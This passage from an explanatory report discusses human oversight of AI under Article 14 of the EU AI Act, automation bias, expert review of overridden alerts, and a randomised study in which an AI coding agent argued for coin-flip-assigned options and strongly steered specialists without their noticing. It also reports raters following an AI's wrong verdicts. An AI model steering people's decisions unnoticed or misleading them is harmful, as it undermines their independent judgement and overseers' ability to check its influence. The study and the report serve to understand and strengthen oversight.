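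Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that in flight-simulator studies of this bias, error rates reached about 55% in cases that pilots could have checked.

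Knowing that an AI can mislead is weak protection by itself. Jain and colleagues' raters followed many wrong verdicts despite repeated reminders. Article 14 doesn't prescribe any kind of explanation, and a provider could comply by stating specific doubts, giving easy access to the evidence or having people decide first. Because Article 14 emphasises overriding the system, it favours explanations that help people find errors. But a provider could also try to comply with a fluent justification and a general warning, and the experiments give little reason to trust that approach.

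Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### When nobody knows the right answer

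Regulators and employers will often have only records of which AI answers people accepted and rejected. How often people follow an AI reveals little about their accuracy unless someone knows which of its answers were right.

Experts can review a sample of decisions, but their standards affect the result. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies in which assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Alert types and criteria differed between studies, so the range doesn't measure disagreement about the same cases, but it does mean that a high override rate can't be called good or bad without examining the cases.

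A decision can also make it impossible to assess whether it was right, as when MIT Solve rejects an idea and so never learns how it would have performed with its support. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the failures of such screening as "by construction, invisible". The researchers used an expert panel as a standard for comparison, but the panel also relied on human judgement and could have missed an unconventional idea for the same reasons the evaluators did.

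Some decisions have no single right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For four choices of method and the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

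Participants chose the agent's option for 86% of the choices of method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake and this was not overreliance in the usual sense. But the coin flips determined most of the analysis, so an honest justification can determine which option people choose when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

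Asking people afterwards would not have revealed this influence. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, while 77% repeated its arguments, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues could detect the effect only because they assigned the agent's preferences at random. They did not test whether an agent that also presented the case for the other option would have left more of the decision to the experts.
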